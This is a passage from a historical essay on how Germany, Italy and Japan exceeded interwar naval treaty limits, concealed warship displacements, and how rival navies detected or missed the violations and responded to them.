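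This could not have lasted once Germany built the H class. A single ship of 56,200 tons would have raised the German total to about 236,000 tons. The 35 percent rule would have allowed that only if Britain had 675,000 tons of capital ships. Germany ended the agreement in April 1939, before work on any H-class ship was far along.

It is less clear that the battleships broke a limit on size. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* were under 35,000 tons even at their true weight. When Germany began the *Bismarck* on 1 July 1936, the only binding limit on the size of a single battleship was the Versailles one, which Britain had set aside. NavWeaps takes the 1935 agreement to have bound Germany to the older treaties as well, but the letters that made up the agreement gave no tonnage for a single ship. The 35,000-ton limit began to apply to Germany in November 1937, when the *Bismarck* was already on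 the slipway, and it rose to 45,000 tons in June 1938.

Siemers argued that this increase had settled the matter. If so, Germany could then have told Britain the true weight of the *Bismarck* without admitting that the ship exceeded the current limit, but it still did not. By then it was mainly hiding the ship's strength. None of these arguments persuaded the tribunal, which found in its judgment, reproduced by PHDN, that Germany had falsified the displacement of its capital ships by 20 percent.

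### Small breaches of Versailles

Germany was evading naval limits long before it had battleships. From 1929 it built three armoured ships that were subject to the 10,000-ton Versailles cap and carried 11-inch guns, far more powerful than any cruiser's. *Characteristics of German pocket battleship Admiral Graf Spee* (Warshipsresearch, 2025) records that in January 1936 Wassner told the Admiralty the last of the three weighed exactly 10,000 tons. Siemers, who presented the error as a minor slip in the arithmetic, gave a corrected average of about 11,300 tons for the three ships, 13 percent over the cap.

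In September 1933 the navy drew up a survey of its own breaches, with an excuse ready for each. In the transcript at PHDN, the prosecutor who presented the survey counted 30 items on equipment and 14 on organisation. Many were minor, such as putting guns on fishery protection boats, which the navy planned to say were for warning shots. The navy had also ordered equipment from firms that the treaty did not allow to make arms. Siemers suggested that these firms partly replaced permitted ones that had dropped out for economic reasons, and Raeder agreed.

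Inspectors were in Germany until the mid-1920s, but they did not stop such breaches. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* records Raeder's testimony about a British officer of the control commission who said goodbye at Kiel in 1925. According to Raeder, the officer told his German hosts, "You have not said a single true word", and then thanked them for lying so cleverly that he might have believed them. Raeder told the story to show that the inspectors thought the breaches trivial, but it also suggests that they knew about them.

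The Allies lost little at first by letting such breaches pass. *Germany's Infringements of the Naval Clauses of the Treaty of Versailles* (2016), an appendix to a history of Hitler's strategy, concludes that all the breaches up to the end of 1934 did little to create a new German navy. Raeder even claimed that Germany had not built all the ships the treaty allowed.

The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* were a much more serious breach. Hitler approved them in 1934 as two more ships of the 10,000-ton type. In June, Raeder asked to enlarge them. Hitler agreed to 18,000 or 19,000 tons but refused a third turret because he did not want to upset the coming talks with Britain. He also told Raeder to keep the increase secret. Hitler approved the full design in March 1935. By then, Raeder said, the agreement with Britain was certain.

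Workers laid the *Scharnhorst*'s keel three days before Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. The German notification gave the date as 14 February 1934, which presumably belonged to the smaller ship that the navy had begun and then abandoned. Either way, Germany openly told Britain that it had started the ship while Versailles still applied, and misstated only the weight.

### Submarines in pieces

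Versailles banned all German submarines, so the navy developed them abroad. Most of the detail comes from an essay by Vice Admiral Kurt Assmann, a historian on the naval staff, which Maxwell-Fyfe read out to Raeder. In 1922 three German shipyards opened a design office in the Netherlands under a Dutch name, with about 30 engineers and draughtsmen. A Dutch yard built two 500-ton submarines for Turkey from the office's plans, with money and help from the German naval command.

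The navy then arranged for a larger boat to be built in Spain. German officers and engineers ran its trials between Cadiz and Cartagena in 1931, and the design became the model for *U-25* and *U-26*. A 250-ton boat built in Finland became the model for *U-1* to *U-24*. German engineers had therefore tested both types at sea, on foreign-owned boats, before Germany could openly own a submarine.

Between 1933 and 1935 the German navy obtained the parts for its first 24 submarines and stored them in sheds. According to Assmann, six small submarines were probably ready for assembly at the start of 1935. He estimated that a small boat needed about four months and a large one ten. The navy commissioned the first boat on 29 June 1935, eleven days after the agreement with Britain made it legal. It completed *U 8* on 13 August. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German submarine U 8 as reported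 to the British Admiralty* (2025) records that Wassner told the Admiralty in October that work on that boat had begun in April.

Germany had prepared its breakout in advance, as Japan had with its convertible cruisers and tenders, and Raeder defended this on similar legal grounds. In the French text of the trial at MRSH Caen, he agrees with Siemers that Versailles banned only building and buying submarines, and adds that it meant building them in Germany. On that reading, a complete set of parts in a shed was lawful until someone assembled them. The tribunal did not have to decide the point, but the argument is weak because the sheds had no purpose except to defeat the ban. It shows how hard it is to write a ban on a finished weapon that also covers every stage before completion.

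Germany sometimes wanted Britain to know about its violations. According to the appendix on the Versailles infringements, it deliberately let news of some of its early building leak out, and announced before the talks that submarine construction had begun, to push Britain towards accepting its terms. It had reason to hide the excess weight of its battleships, however, because that was useful only while Britain did not know about it.

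It is doubtful whether Germany then broke the submarine limits of the 1935 agreement. Assmann thought Germany had complied with it least on submarines. He wrote that Germany could have had about 55 boats by 1938 but had 118 "completed and under construction". If the 118 figure was for 1938, the violation was large. Even at 250 tons each, 118 boats would total 29,500 tons, while the limit was 23,715 tons, 45 percent of the British allowance of 52,700.

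But Assmann's footnote cited a budget document from 1942, and Raeder suggested that the 118 included boats planned after December 1938, when Germany claimed its right to equality with Britain. He also said the navy had not even reached 45 percent in 1938. The judgment quoted Assmann's opinion but not his numbers. The appendix concludes that Germany's expansion stayed within the limits agreed in 1935, which seems more likely on this evidence.

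All these witnesses had motives to distort the truth. Raeder, on trial for his life, played down the breaches. The navy's own writers often had the opposite incentive. *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937) is a secret official history of the concealed rearmament, and Raeder said it was written to answer Nazis who accused the navy of having done too little before 1933. Officers facing that charge would naturally emphasize their cheating. C-23 is better evidence than Raeder's testimony or Schuessler's history because its author had nobody to impress and its readers needed the true weights for their work.

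### Italy's cruisers and battleships

The Italian case depends mostly on the weights of the ships, because no court went through the Italian navy's files in the same way. Between 1929 and 1931 Italy began four heavy cruisers of the *Zara* class, under the Washington limit of 10,000 tons. Its previous heavy cruisers had been very fast, with an armour belt only 70 millimetres thick. The *Zara* class had a belt of 150 millimetres. To save weight, the designers gave up some speed and left out torpedo tubes, but commonly published figures for the four ships still run from about 11,300 to 11,700 tons, or 13 to 17 percent over the limit. British officers later had a chance to check one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it needed a dock.

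The designers probably expected the excess. Armour plate is among the easiest parts of a ship to weigh in advance, and the navy wanted more than twice the thickness on a ship already near the limit. But without the design papers, this is an inference about what competent designers must have known.

Italy's battleships are better documented. Regia Marina's *Battleships Littorio or Vittorio Veneto Class* explains that the London treaty of 1930 let Italy build 70,000 tons of replacement capital ships during the general pause in construction. That was exactly enough for two ships at the Washington limit of 35,000 tons each, which still applied, and Italy began the *Littorio* and the *Vittorio Veneto* in October 1934. According to the Manawatu Standard's *Sea Terrors* (1934), newspapers reported that the ships would weigh 35,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns. The guns were in fact 15-inch, and the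 ships were heavier than reported.

Weapons and Warfare reports that once the shipyards had drawn up the final plans, a new calculation gave a standard displacement of 38,600 tons. By the time the ships entered service, it was well over 41,000. These are probably metric tons, because the same account puts the fully loaded weight at over 45,700, and NavWeaps lists the *Vittorio Veneto* at 45,029 long tons, or about 45,750 metric. If so, the new calculation came to about 38,000 long tons, the unit the treaties used, and each finished ship to at least 40,400. Together the two ships displaced at least 80,800 long tons, against an allowance of 70,000.

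An Italian account at Regia Nave Roma says that builders had to sacrifice essential qualities to stay within the treaty limit. They did not stay within it, though the limit may well have required some sacrifices, since the ships might have been heavier still without it. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Littorio Class* (1943), an American recognition sheet, still listed the ships at the declared 35,000 tons more than a year after the United States and Italy went to war.

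By the time the two ships were finished in 1940, Italy had joined the 1936 treaty, which allowed 45,000 tons. Italy committed the violation in 1934, when it began building them to a design that would exceed the limit then in force. It matters a good deal how early the Italians knew the design would exceed the limit, but the published account does not date the new calculation.

### How far honest navies went over

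Some excess weight is ordinary, because designers underestimate, shipyards use thicker plates than the drawings call for, and officers ask for extra equipment during construction. Other navies' battleships give some idea of how much this adds. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck vs Prince of Wales* puts the British *Prince of Wales* at 38,600 metric tons, or about 37,990 long tons. Commonly published figures are about 36,600 long tons for the American *North Carolina* and 37,250 for the French *Richelieu*.

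| Ship or class | Size limit when begun | Declared or planned tons | Standard tons | Excess over declared or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* (Japan, first two) | 10,000 | 8,500 | about 11,100 | 31% |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | no figure agreed with Britain | 35,000 | 43,280 | 24% |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany) | 10,000 (Versailles) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| *Zara* (Italy) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,700 | 13 to 17% |
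| *Littorio* (Italy) | 35,000 | 35,000 | at least 40,400 | at least 15% |
| *Myoko* (Japan) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,980 to 11,460 | 10 to 15% |
| *Takao* (Japan) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,350 | 14% |
| German armoured ships (average) | 10,000 (Versailles) | 10,000 | about 11,300 | 13% |
| *Prince of Wales* (Britain) | none in force | 35,000 | 37,990 | 9% |
| *Richelieu* (France) | 35,000 | 35,000 | about 37,250 | 6% |
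| *North Carolina* (United States) | 35,000 | 35,000 | about 36,600 | 5% |
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 9,100 | −9% |

The Japanese, German and Italian ships were all further overweight than the rest, but only one percentage point separates the *Prince of Wales* from the lowest estimate for the *Myoko*. A foreign government that somehow learned only these weights could reasonably have suspected the *Mogami* and the *Bismarck* of deliberate cheating. It would have had much more trouble judging whether a cruiser that was 13 percent over was also deliberate cheating.

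Judging what a navy intended requires evidence beyond a ship's finished weight, such as a design that was already too heavy before work began or a report that officers knew was false when they sent it. Both kinds of evidence exist for the *Bismarck* and the *Mogami*. The *Littorio* had an overweight design, but the date of that design is uncertain. For the *Takao* and the German armoured ships, there is little evidence beyond the finished weight and a declaration that nobody corrected.

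The direction of the errors also suggests cheating. Honest mistakes should sometimes leave a ship too light, as happened with the *Pensacola*, and none of the Japanese, German or Italian ships in the table is too light. But writers on the treaties single out these ships because they were overweight, so the table cannot show how often those navies built ships that were too light.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to Britain, the United States and France. Their three battleships entered service in 1940 or 1941, when the limit had risen to 45,000 tons and navies were adding anti-aircraft guns and other equipment to every ship because of the war. Designers who let the weight increase after June 1938 broke no limit, and they might well have been stricter if the old limit had still applied.

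## What intelligence files show rivals knew

Foreign navies did not know the true weights of these ships. The German table of actual and notified tonnages stayed in a Berlin file until prosecutors read from it at Nuremberg on 27 November 1945 (transcript at PHDN), more than nine years after work on the *Bismarck* began. Until then, rivals had to judge a ship from its owner's declarations, photographs, attachés' reports, and occasionally a decoded message or a lucky accident.

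### Weighing a ship on paper

The British navy's architects, called constructors, could estimate a foreign ship's weight from its length, beam and draught if they could judge its block coefficient, the share of a box with those dimensions that the hull fills. A slow cargo ship fills at least three quarters of its box, while a fast warship, with its long tapering ends, fills about half.

The figures for the *Bismarck* show how a false draught defeats the method. The memorandum at the Nuremberg Trials Project gives the ship's length as 241 metres and its beam as 36. At the true draught of 8.69 metres, the box would hold about 76,100 long tons of seawater, and the ship's 41,700 tons were 54.8 percent of that. At the notified draught of 7.90 metres, the box would hold 69,100 tons, and the notified 35,000 tons were 50.6 percent.

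A constructor in London had no drawings of the hull, so he had to guess the percentage. Suppose he considered 50 to 56 percent reasonable for a fast battleship.

| Share of the box filled | Estimated tons at the notified draught | Estimated tons at the true draught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34,600 | 38,000 |
| 52% | 36,000 | 39,600 |
| 54% | 37,300 | 41,100 |
| 56% | 38,700 | 42,600 |

With the true draught, he would have found the ship at least 3,000 tons overweight whichever share he chose. His middle estimate using the false draught would have been about 36,600 tons, 5 percent over the limit. The American *North Carolina* was over by as much, though the United States had not intended to cheat.

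A ship's speed and engine power offered a second check on its weight, because the power a ship needs rises with its weight and with roughly the cube of its speed. NavWeaps lists 136,000 horsepower for the *Bismarck* at 29.0 knots, and 147,900 at 30.1 knots with the engines overloaded. By the usual rule of thumb, a similar ship of 35,000 tons would have reached about 30.1 knots at normal power. The hidden 6,700 tons slowed the ship by about one knot, which its engineers could recover by running the engines 9 percent harder. A dirty hull or a rough sea can slow a ship by as much. To learn anything from this check, the British would have needed the true engine power, an accurately timed run and the weight of fuel on board.

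Seeing the ship in harbour would have been of limited help. A photograph shows how high the deck stands above the water but not how far the hull extends below it. The *Bismarck*'s hull was 15 metres deep, so at standard displacement about 6.3 metres of its side would have shown above the water, instead of the 7.1 metres implied by the notified draught. An observer who did not know the hull's depth could not have told which draught was right. Even one who could read the draught marks painted on the bow and stern had to allow for fuel. NavWeaps gives a fully loaded draught of 9.99 metres, 1.3 metres more than at standard displacement, so full tanks changed the draught by more than the roughly 0.8 metres that Germany had concealed.

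Britain had no chance to see the finished *Bismarck* in peacetime. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics*, the shipyard launched the hull in February 1939 and the navy commissioned the ship in August 1940. A newly launched hull floats high because most of the heavy equipment has not been installed, and the *Bismarck* first floated at its working draught when Britain and Germany were already at war.

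The false draught that the German navy gave for the *Bismarck* was not quite consistent with the ship's false weight. The false figures for the planned H class fitted each other more closely, so the navy may have been getting better at making them consistent.

### What the Admiralty accepted

Captain Wassner, the German attaché in London, delivered several such notices. Attachés, who were the main check on other navies' declarations, also delivered their own navy's false ones. On 13 November 1935, Wassner declared two heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons each, along with the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* (2025). Commonly published figures put the cruisers at about 14,000 tons, an even larger proportional excess than the *Bismarck*'s.

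| Ships | Declared tons | Declared length × beam × draught (metres) | Share of the box filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* | 26,000 | 226 × 30 × 7.5 | 50.7% |
| *Blücher*, *Admiral Hipper* | 10,000 | 195 × 21.3 × 4.7 | 50.8% |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* | 10,000 | 181.7 × 21.66 × 5.0 | 50.4% |
| *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | 35,000 | 241 × 36 × 7.9 | 50.6% |

On the declared figures, an armoured raider, a cruiser and two classes of battleship all filled nearly the same share of the box. On the true figures, the *Scharnhorst* filled 53.5 percent and the *Bismarck* 54.8. Someone in Berlin may have chosen the weight to declare and then used a standard percentage to work out a matching draught. If so, the draught gave the British no independent evidence, because it was derived from the declared weight. This is a guess, and the H class, at 52 to 53 percent, does not fit the pattern. But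 a suspicious constructor could have noticed the coincidence from the notices alone.

The weight declared for the *Admiral Graf Spee* is harder to excuse as an old design figure. Warshipsresearch records that Germany completed the ship on 6 January 1936, and Wassner declared it eight days later. By then, German officers could have worked out its weight from the draught marks. In May 1937 the ship anchored off Portsmouth for the coronation naval review, as did the Japanese heavy cruiser *Ashigara*, one of the overweight *Myoko* class. British officers could study both ships at length, but they did not get the ships' drawings or learn how much fuel was aboard from the visit.

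According to an unsigned account at Weapons and Warfare, the Admiralty received the *Bismarck*'s declared dimensions in July 1936. The Director of Naval Construction, the navy's chief designer, took the shallow draught as a sign that Germany had the Baltic in mind, where shallow water makes a deep ship awkward. This explanation was reasonable, but it treated a false figure as evidence of German strategy. By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division thought that Germany was probably lying, and that the ship was heavier and deeper than declared and perhaps meant for ocean raiding. The account says their superiors found this politically inconvenient.

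The Admiralty kept 35,000 tons as its working figure, but historians disagree about how far it had been fooled. *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys* (Wark 1983) drew on F. H. Hinsley's official history of British wartime intelligence and the memoirs of John Godfrey, who took over naval intelligence in 1939. The "myth" in the title is the belief that Germany was building its fleet mainly for use against the Soviet Union in the Baltic. Officers who believed this had less reason to question a shallow draught.

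As its title suggests, Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996) drew attention to existing suspicions that Germany was cheating. In *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-1939* (1998), Maiolo challenged the older picture of a navy in retreat and argued that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Germany was far more rational than earlier historians had thought. Maiolo also described Hitler as inadvertently helping Britain by ignoring his own naval staff.

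These accounts can be reconciled, because the arithmetic suggests that the doubters were right but could not prove it. From the notified dimensions, they could have shown a probable excess of one or two thousand tons, which an honest shipyard might have produced by accident. To show the real excess, they needed the true draught, which only Germany had. The same figures could therefore support both officers who wanted to believe the notice and those who distrusted it. The *Bismarck* is best counted as a missed violation, though some observers suspected the truth.

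### The *Gorizia* in dock

Britain learned by accident that the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* weighed well over the 10,000 tons allowed. In August 1936, in the first weeks of the Spanish Civil War, an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the ship at Tangier, and British officers worked out its weight while it was at the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs.

A dry dock lets staff measure most of what they need to work out a ship's displacement. They can read the draught at the bow and stern before the water is pumped out, then measure the hull directly to find its underwater volume. The main thing they still have to estimate is the weight of fuel and reserve boiler water on board. Commonly published figures put this at about 2,600 tons for a fully loaded *Gorizia*, so an error of a tenth of the full load would change the result by 260 tons. The ship was 1,300 to 1,700 tons over the limit,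 enough to make a hull of its size sit roughly a foot and a half to two feet lower in the water. The officers could therefore be confident that it was over the limit without knowing the exact weight of fuel.

One visit thus revealed the *Gorizia*'s excess weight, which more than four and a half years of watching from outside apparently had not. It also provided evidence about her three sister ships, which had the same design. If all four had a similar excess, Italy had hidden 5,000 to 7,000 tons, more than half the weight of another heavy cruiser.

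The measurement could also have exposed Germany's cruisers. Nine months earlier, Wassner had declared dimensions for the *Blücher* and *Admiral Hipper* that made their length times beam about a tenth larger than the *Gorizia*'s. Each carried the same number of 8-inch guns as the Italian ship. A hull of that size with the *Gorizia*'s draft and shape would weigh between 12,000 and 13,000 tons. A constructor who believed the German declaration had to accept that the larger ships were more than a thousand tons lighter than the *Gorizia*. Germany had declared the true length and beam because anyone could check them, and these figures became useful evidence once Britain had a ship of known weight for comparison.

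Britain made no protest over the *Gorizia*, and Italy's treaty limits expired four months later, so the correct detection had no effect. American recognition cards kept using Italy's official figures for cruisers, as they had for the *Littorio*. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Bolzano* (1943) listed the heavy cruiser at exactly 10,000 tons standard, although commonly published figures are nearly 11,000. The cards helped lookouts recognise silhouettes, so their compilers may not have cared much about weight.

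### Cardboard or a lie

Books on warship design often repeat a British joke about Japan's *Mogami*. When a senior constructor heard what the Japanese claimed to have fitted into 8,500 tons, he supposedly replied that they were either building the ship out of cardboard or lying. Writers usually attribute the remark to the Director of Naval Construction, but the wording varies, and they seldom give a date or cite an Admiralty document. The story may well be genuine, but without a document it is weak evidence that the Admiralty had formally concluded that Japan was cheating.

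A newspaper article from September 1938, held by Papers Past, shows the same reasoning. Its source noted that British designers had calculated they could fit only twelve 6-inch guns into the *Southampton* class, at 9,000 tons. The *Mogami* had fifteen guns of slightly larger calibre and twelve torpedo tubes on a declared 8,500 tons. The source also knew that the Japanese ships had joined the fleet late and that some had spent more than a year in the dockyards.

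He concluded from this that Japan had overloaded its ships, and did not consider that the declared weight might be false. He also wrongly reported that the dockyards had removed a main turret from some or all of the class to keep the ships upright. He counted six ships in a class of four, and dated the capsizing of the *Tomozuru* to 1936 instead of 1934.

Both of the joke's explanations were right about the *Mogami*. Its hull was weak and unstable, and Japan had also lied about its weight. Observers who knew that Japanese ships were breaking in storms could more easily overlook the lie, because weak construction seemed to explain why the ships were so light. This mistake was also likely to make a rival complacent, since a navy that thought the *Mogami* was a top-heavy ship of 8,500 tons would underrate the repaired ship, which had a sound hull and displaced 11,200 tons.

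Foreign figures for the *Mogami*'s draught did not settle whether Japan had understated the ship's weight. Warshipsresearch (2017) quotes an American naval journal of July 1937, which gave the ship's dimensions as 630 by 60 by 18 feet and thought the long, wide and shallow shape typical of Japanese shipbuilding. At the declared 8,500 tons, the hull would have filled only 44 percent of a box with those dimensions, which is very slim for a cruiser and suggests the declared weight was too low. But if the ship drew 18 feet with 2,000 tons of fuel and water aboard, the share rises to 54 percent, and the declared weight is believable.

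The card that the Division of Naval Intelligence issued in October 1942 gave a draught of 14 feet 9 inches, three and a quarter feet less than the journal's figure. On a hull of that size, the difference represents about 2,500 tons, close to the weight of the ship's fuel, so the journal had probably published a loaded draught and the card a draught that matched the official weight. The card's estimate of 14,000 tons cannot be right for that draught, because the hull would have had to fill 88 percent of a box with the same length, beam and draught, like a barge. The card's compilers had evidently stopped believing the declared weight but had not revised the matching dimensions. They also listed the beam from before Japan added the bulges, and gave the engines 90,000 horsepower, compared with 152,000 in commonly published figures.

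American intelligence suspected the truth about the *Mogami*'s weight by 1942, but was still wrong about the ship's shape and engines. No government had usable evidence of the violation while the treaties still bound Japan.

### The *Nagato*'s speed

The US Navy had more success with radio. Its codebreaking office, the "Research Desk", opened in 1924 under Lieutenant Laurance Safford and started with a stolen copy of a Japanese naval code. In *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, Safford (1952) recalled that in about 1922 a team picked the lock of a safe belonging to the Japanese consul general in New York and photographed the code page by page. They photographed it again a year or two later to get the printed changes. Japan used that code until December 1930. US Navy analysts, including Agnes Driscoll, then worked out its replacement without a stolen copy.

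In 1936 the office decoded a message about the trials of the battleship *Nagato*, which Japan had just rebuilt. The ship had reached more than 26 knots. American officers had believed that the *Nagato* and its sister, the *Mutsu*, could make only 23½, and were designing their own new battleships for 24. A fleet two knots faster than its opponent can refuse to fight, or change the range by about 4,000 yards in an hour, and the Naval War College had shown how much depended on fighting at the right range. According to Safford, the news alarmed the Navy Department's leaders. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on ship design, raised the speed of the *North Carolina* and *Washington* to 27 knots, and that of later battleships to 28.

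By the cube rule, going from 24 knots to 27 takes about 42 percent more power, so the decision used up scarce weight in a ship limited to 35,000 tons. The decision is the clearest case of intelligence changing what a treaty navy built. But the intelligence did not concern a violation, because no treaty limited speed, and until the end of 1936 Japan had to report only the weight and dimensions of its battleships. The American navy's response, improving its own ships, was also lawful.

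Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history published by the US National Security Agency, tells the same story, except that he applies the 27 knots to modernised ships and the 28 to new ones. Safford's version fits the ships better, since the *North Carolina* was a new design.

The speed itself is more doubtful. Commonly published figures put the *Nagato*'s speed at 26.5 knots when it was new in 1920 and only about 25 after the rebuilding, which had made it wider and heavier. Safford was writing sixteen years after the event, about an office he had founded, and he may have confused the two figures, or the message itself may have contained the mistake. Either way, the American estimate had been about three knots too low for the sixteen years since 1920, even though the *Nagato* was a front-line ship that attachés could see in harbour.

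Safford also claimed the new American ships were faster than Japan's battleships. He believed the four older *Kongo*-class ships made 26 knots, like the *Nagato*, but commonly published figures put their speed at about 30 knots after their second rebuilding in the 1930s. Officers could correct one estimate using the decoded message, but it may have made them too confident about another.

### What codebreaking could check

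Codebreaking worked best on fleets at sea, which had to use radio. In 1930 the office followed the Japanese navy's grand manoeuvres and learned that they were cover for a full mobilisation. In 1933, when it could not yet read the new code, it still learned a good deal about Japan's plans by studying who was sending messages to whom and how often. But a shipyard had no need to radio a ship's weight to Tokyo. Safford regretted that his office never learned the tonnage, speed or gun calibre of the *Yamato*, because the Japanese "never sent this information by radio". His history mentions no decoded message about the weight of a treaty cruiser.

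In October 1940, the U.S. Navy's acting chief, R. E. Ingersoll, signed a status report that listed the main Japanese naval codes then in use. One was for materiel (ships' equipment and supplies), so it was the most likely to carry technical facts about ships. The Americans were getting no current information from it but hoped to be reading most of it within six months.

Gossip came closer to the truth about the *Yamato*. In March 1937, more than seven months before the keel was laid, a Washington newspaper reported that naval circles expected Japan to build one or two ships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The report, reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937), was within a tenth of an inch on the guns but 18,000 tons too low on the weight. The Japanese press denied it. Officers could not confirm the rumour, and the American navy chose 16-inch guns for its own new ships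 because Japan had openly refused the 14-inch limit.

The office was also short of people. In 1936 it had 109, including radio operators, and it never had enough Japanese translators. Parker notes that the final report on the 1933 manoeuvres was not ready until 1937. Between 1931 and 1933, the chief of naval operations, William Pratt, refused to let the Office of Naval Intelligence see any of the thousands of messages decoded each year. He was retaliating because its acting director had returned to the Treasury a secret fund that had helped pay for the codebreaking. During this quarrel, Japan finished its four *Takao* cruisers and laid down the first *Mogami* ships. The officers responsible for watching the Japanese navy could not check the decoded messages for the ships' weights, though the messages might not have revealed them.

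A decoded message is also hard to use as evidence against a cheat. If Washington had accused Japan on the strength of one, Japan would probably have changed its codes. When Japan changed its main naval code in October 1938, apparently as a routine precaution, the office suffered what Safford called a severe though temporary setback. The navy did not share its success with even the US Army, on the principle that "a secret divulged to a third party is no longer a secret". Codebreaking could therefore help a navy plan its own ships, as it did in 1936, but was much less useful for holding another government to a treaty. Attachés' reports were often vague, but a diplomat could mention one without losing the source.

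### The closed islands

Rivals could also suspect more cheating than the facts supported. Japan had taken the Marianas, the Carolines and the Marshalls from Germany in 1914 and governed them after the war under a League of Nations mandate that prohibited military bases and fortifications. The islands lay across the American route to the Philippines. If Japan had secretly built bases there, an American fleet would have lost even more strength on the way than its planners assumed.

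Japan discouraged foreigners from visiting the islands, and American officers took this as a sign that it had something to hide. Earl Ellis, a US Marine officer who had drawn up a plan in 1921 for capturing the islands, went there posing as a civilian and died on Palau in May 1923. Rumours of murder followed, although his heavy drinking is a likelier explanation. Washington learned little about the islands from his journey, but his mysterious death strengthened the suspicion.

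In 1929 the US Navy opened a listening station on Guam, in the middle of the Japanese islands. Parker writes that at their height the Japanese manoeuvres typically reached as far as Saipan and Palau. The station's operators could therefore tell when warships were operating near the islands, but not whether anyone was building gun positions ashore. Knowing that the fleet exercised there probably made secret bases more believable, even though a fleet can exercise in open water without a base nearby.

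Historians working later from Japanese records found little military construction on the islands before the late 1930s. Japan built airfields and harbour works there from the middle of the decade, but these had civilian as well as military uses, so it is hard to date the first violation exactly. The claim that Japan was fortifying the islands in the 1920s, when the Washington treaty was new, was false. Americans still thought of Truk, in the Carolines, as a great fortress during the war, but in February 1944 their carriers destroyed more than 250 aircraft and nearly fifty ships there in two days, while 40 Americans died. The raid is only partial evidence of weak defences, since Japan had already withdrawn its main warships.

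Japan gained little from this secrecy in the 1920s. It had few fortifications to hide, and keeping visitors out made its largest rival assume the worst. A tour of the islands could have disproved the rumours about as quickly as the Gibraltar dockyard confirmed the weight of the *Gorizia*. Japan may have had other reasons to refuse visitors, such as pride or a wish to keep the option of building bases later.

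The long false alarm also made the real warning harder to recognise. In December 1941 Japanese bombers flew from bases in the Marshalls to attack the American base on Wake Island. American officers had been predicting such bases for almost twenty years, so they could not tell from the prediction when Japan actually began to build them.

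## What government records show about responses to cheating

Britain never protested to Italy about the *Gorizia*. The ship was in the Gibraltar dockyard from 26 August to 8 September 1936, according to a list in Hansard (1938) of foreign warships repaired in British yards. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island writes that British staff quietly reported the excess weight to their superiors, and that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised it with Rome. We can only infer Eden's reasons, but other British decisions from the same weeks give good clues.

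### The *Gorizia* and the old submarines

On 31 August, with the *Gorizia* still in dock, Japan announced that it would keep more old destroyers and submarines than the 1930 treaty allowed. Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office told the American ambassador that Britain had not decided what to do, but did not see the practical consequences of 15,598 tons of extra submarines as "very alarming" (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The excess was 30 percent of Japan's submarine allowance and at least nine times the *Gorizia*'s excess tonnage. Officials who could take that calmly were unlikely to start a quarrel over one cruiser, although submarines near the end of their lives were worth less per ton than a new heavy cruiser.

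Britain was also exceeding the 1930 limits. In May it had given formal notice that it would keep extra destroyers and shift tonnage between its cruiser classes, and United Press Association's *Britain to Exceed Treaty Limits* reported that Washington would not object. The 1930 escalator clause allowed this in response to threatening building by Italy, so Britain could lawfully have answered the *Zara* class without accusing Italy of cheating, but it does not seem to have thought the Italian cruisers warranted a response.

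A protest would have achieved little. Italy could have disputed the allowance for fuel, and its treaty limits were due to expire in only four months. Britain also wanted Italy to sign the new treaty of 1936. Italy had refused while the League of Nations kept sanctions on it, but the League had lifted them in July, so a public accusation in September would have been badly timed. Britain was also trying to keep Italy from intervening further in the Spanish Civil War, which may have mattered just as much.

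Britain eventually got Italy's signature. In June 1938 British officials were keeping Italy fully informed of the talks on a larger battleship, but would do nothing formal until Italy joined the treaty. Italy joined on 2 December, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows that Italy accepted the new 45,000-ton limit the same day. The Auckland Star reported that Britain promised to tell Italy at once if building elsewhere in Europe made Britain go above 40,000 tons. Britain may have kept quiet in 1936 to get Italy's signature, which the war made worthless nine months after Italy joined.

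### What the Admiralty wanted from Germany

In March 1935 Hitler told the British ambassador that Germany insisted on equality with France but wanted only about 35 percent of Britain's naval strength. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Atherton) to the Secretary of State* reported that the Foreign Office disliked the offer. Foreign Secretary John Simon meant to argue in Berlin that ratios were futile and that governments should discuss their building programmes instead. When the Germans came to London in June, they refused to discuss anything else until Britain accepted the 35 percent, which it did.

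The Admiralty wanted the naval pact with Germany more than the diplomats did. Burns and Urquidi found that civilians had pushed for nearly every other arms control agreement between the wars. The admirals wanted information about German shipbuilding and to avoid a race in ship numbers.

They also cared about which ships Germany built. In Joseph Maiolo's account, the Admiralty hoped to steer Germany towards a balanced fleet, a smaller copy of the British one, because the Royal Navy knew how to beat such a fleet. It was more afraid of a navy of submarines and fast raiders that would attack trade. The 35 percent rule helped because it applied to each class of ship separately. British limits across all classes added up to about 1.2 million tons, so Germany's share was about 420,000. If Germany had been free to use a tenth of that for 500-ton submarines, it could have had 84. The submarine limit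 of 23,715 tons allowed 47. Germany's right to claim equality in submarines weakened this protection, because equality would raise the number to 105.

Cheating on battleship weight did little to upset this plan. The *Bismarck* was stronger than the Admiralty expected, but it was still a battleship, and it used up steel, guns and skilled labour that could have gone into dozens of submarines. The German notices were false about weight and draught but fairly accurate about the number of ships and their guns, so the Admiralty got much of the information it wanted. Its senior officers were working with the figure of 35,000 tons, however, so the Admiralty did not knowingly accept 6,700 hidden tons in return.

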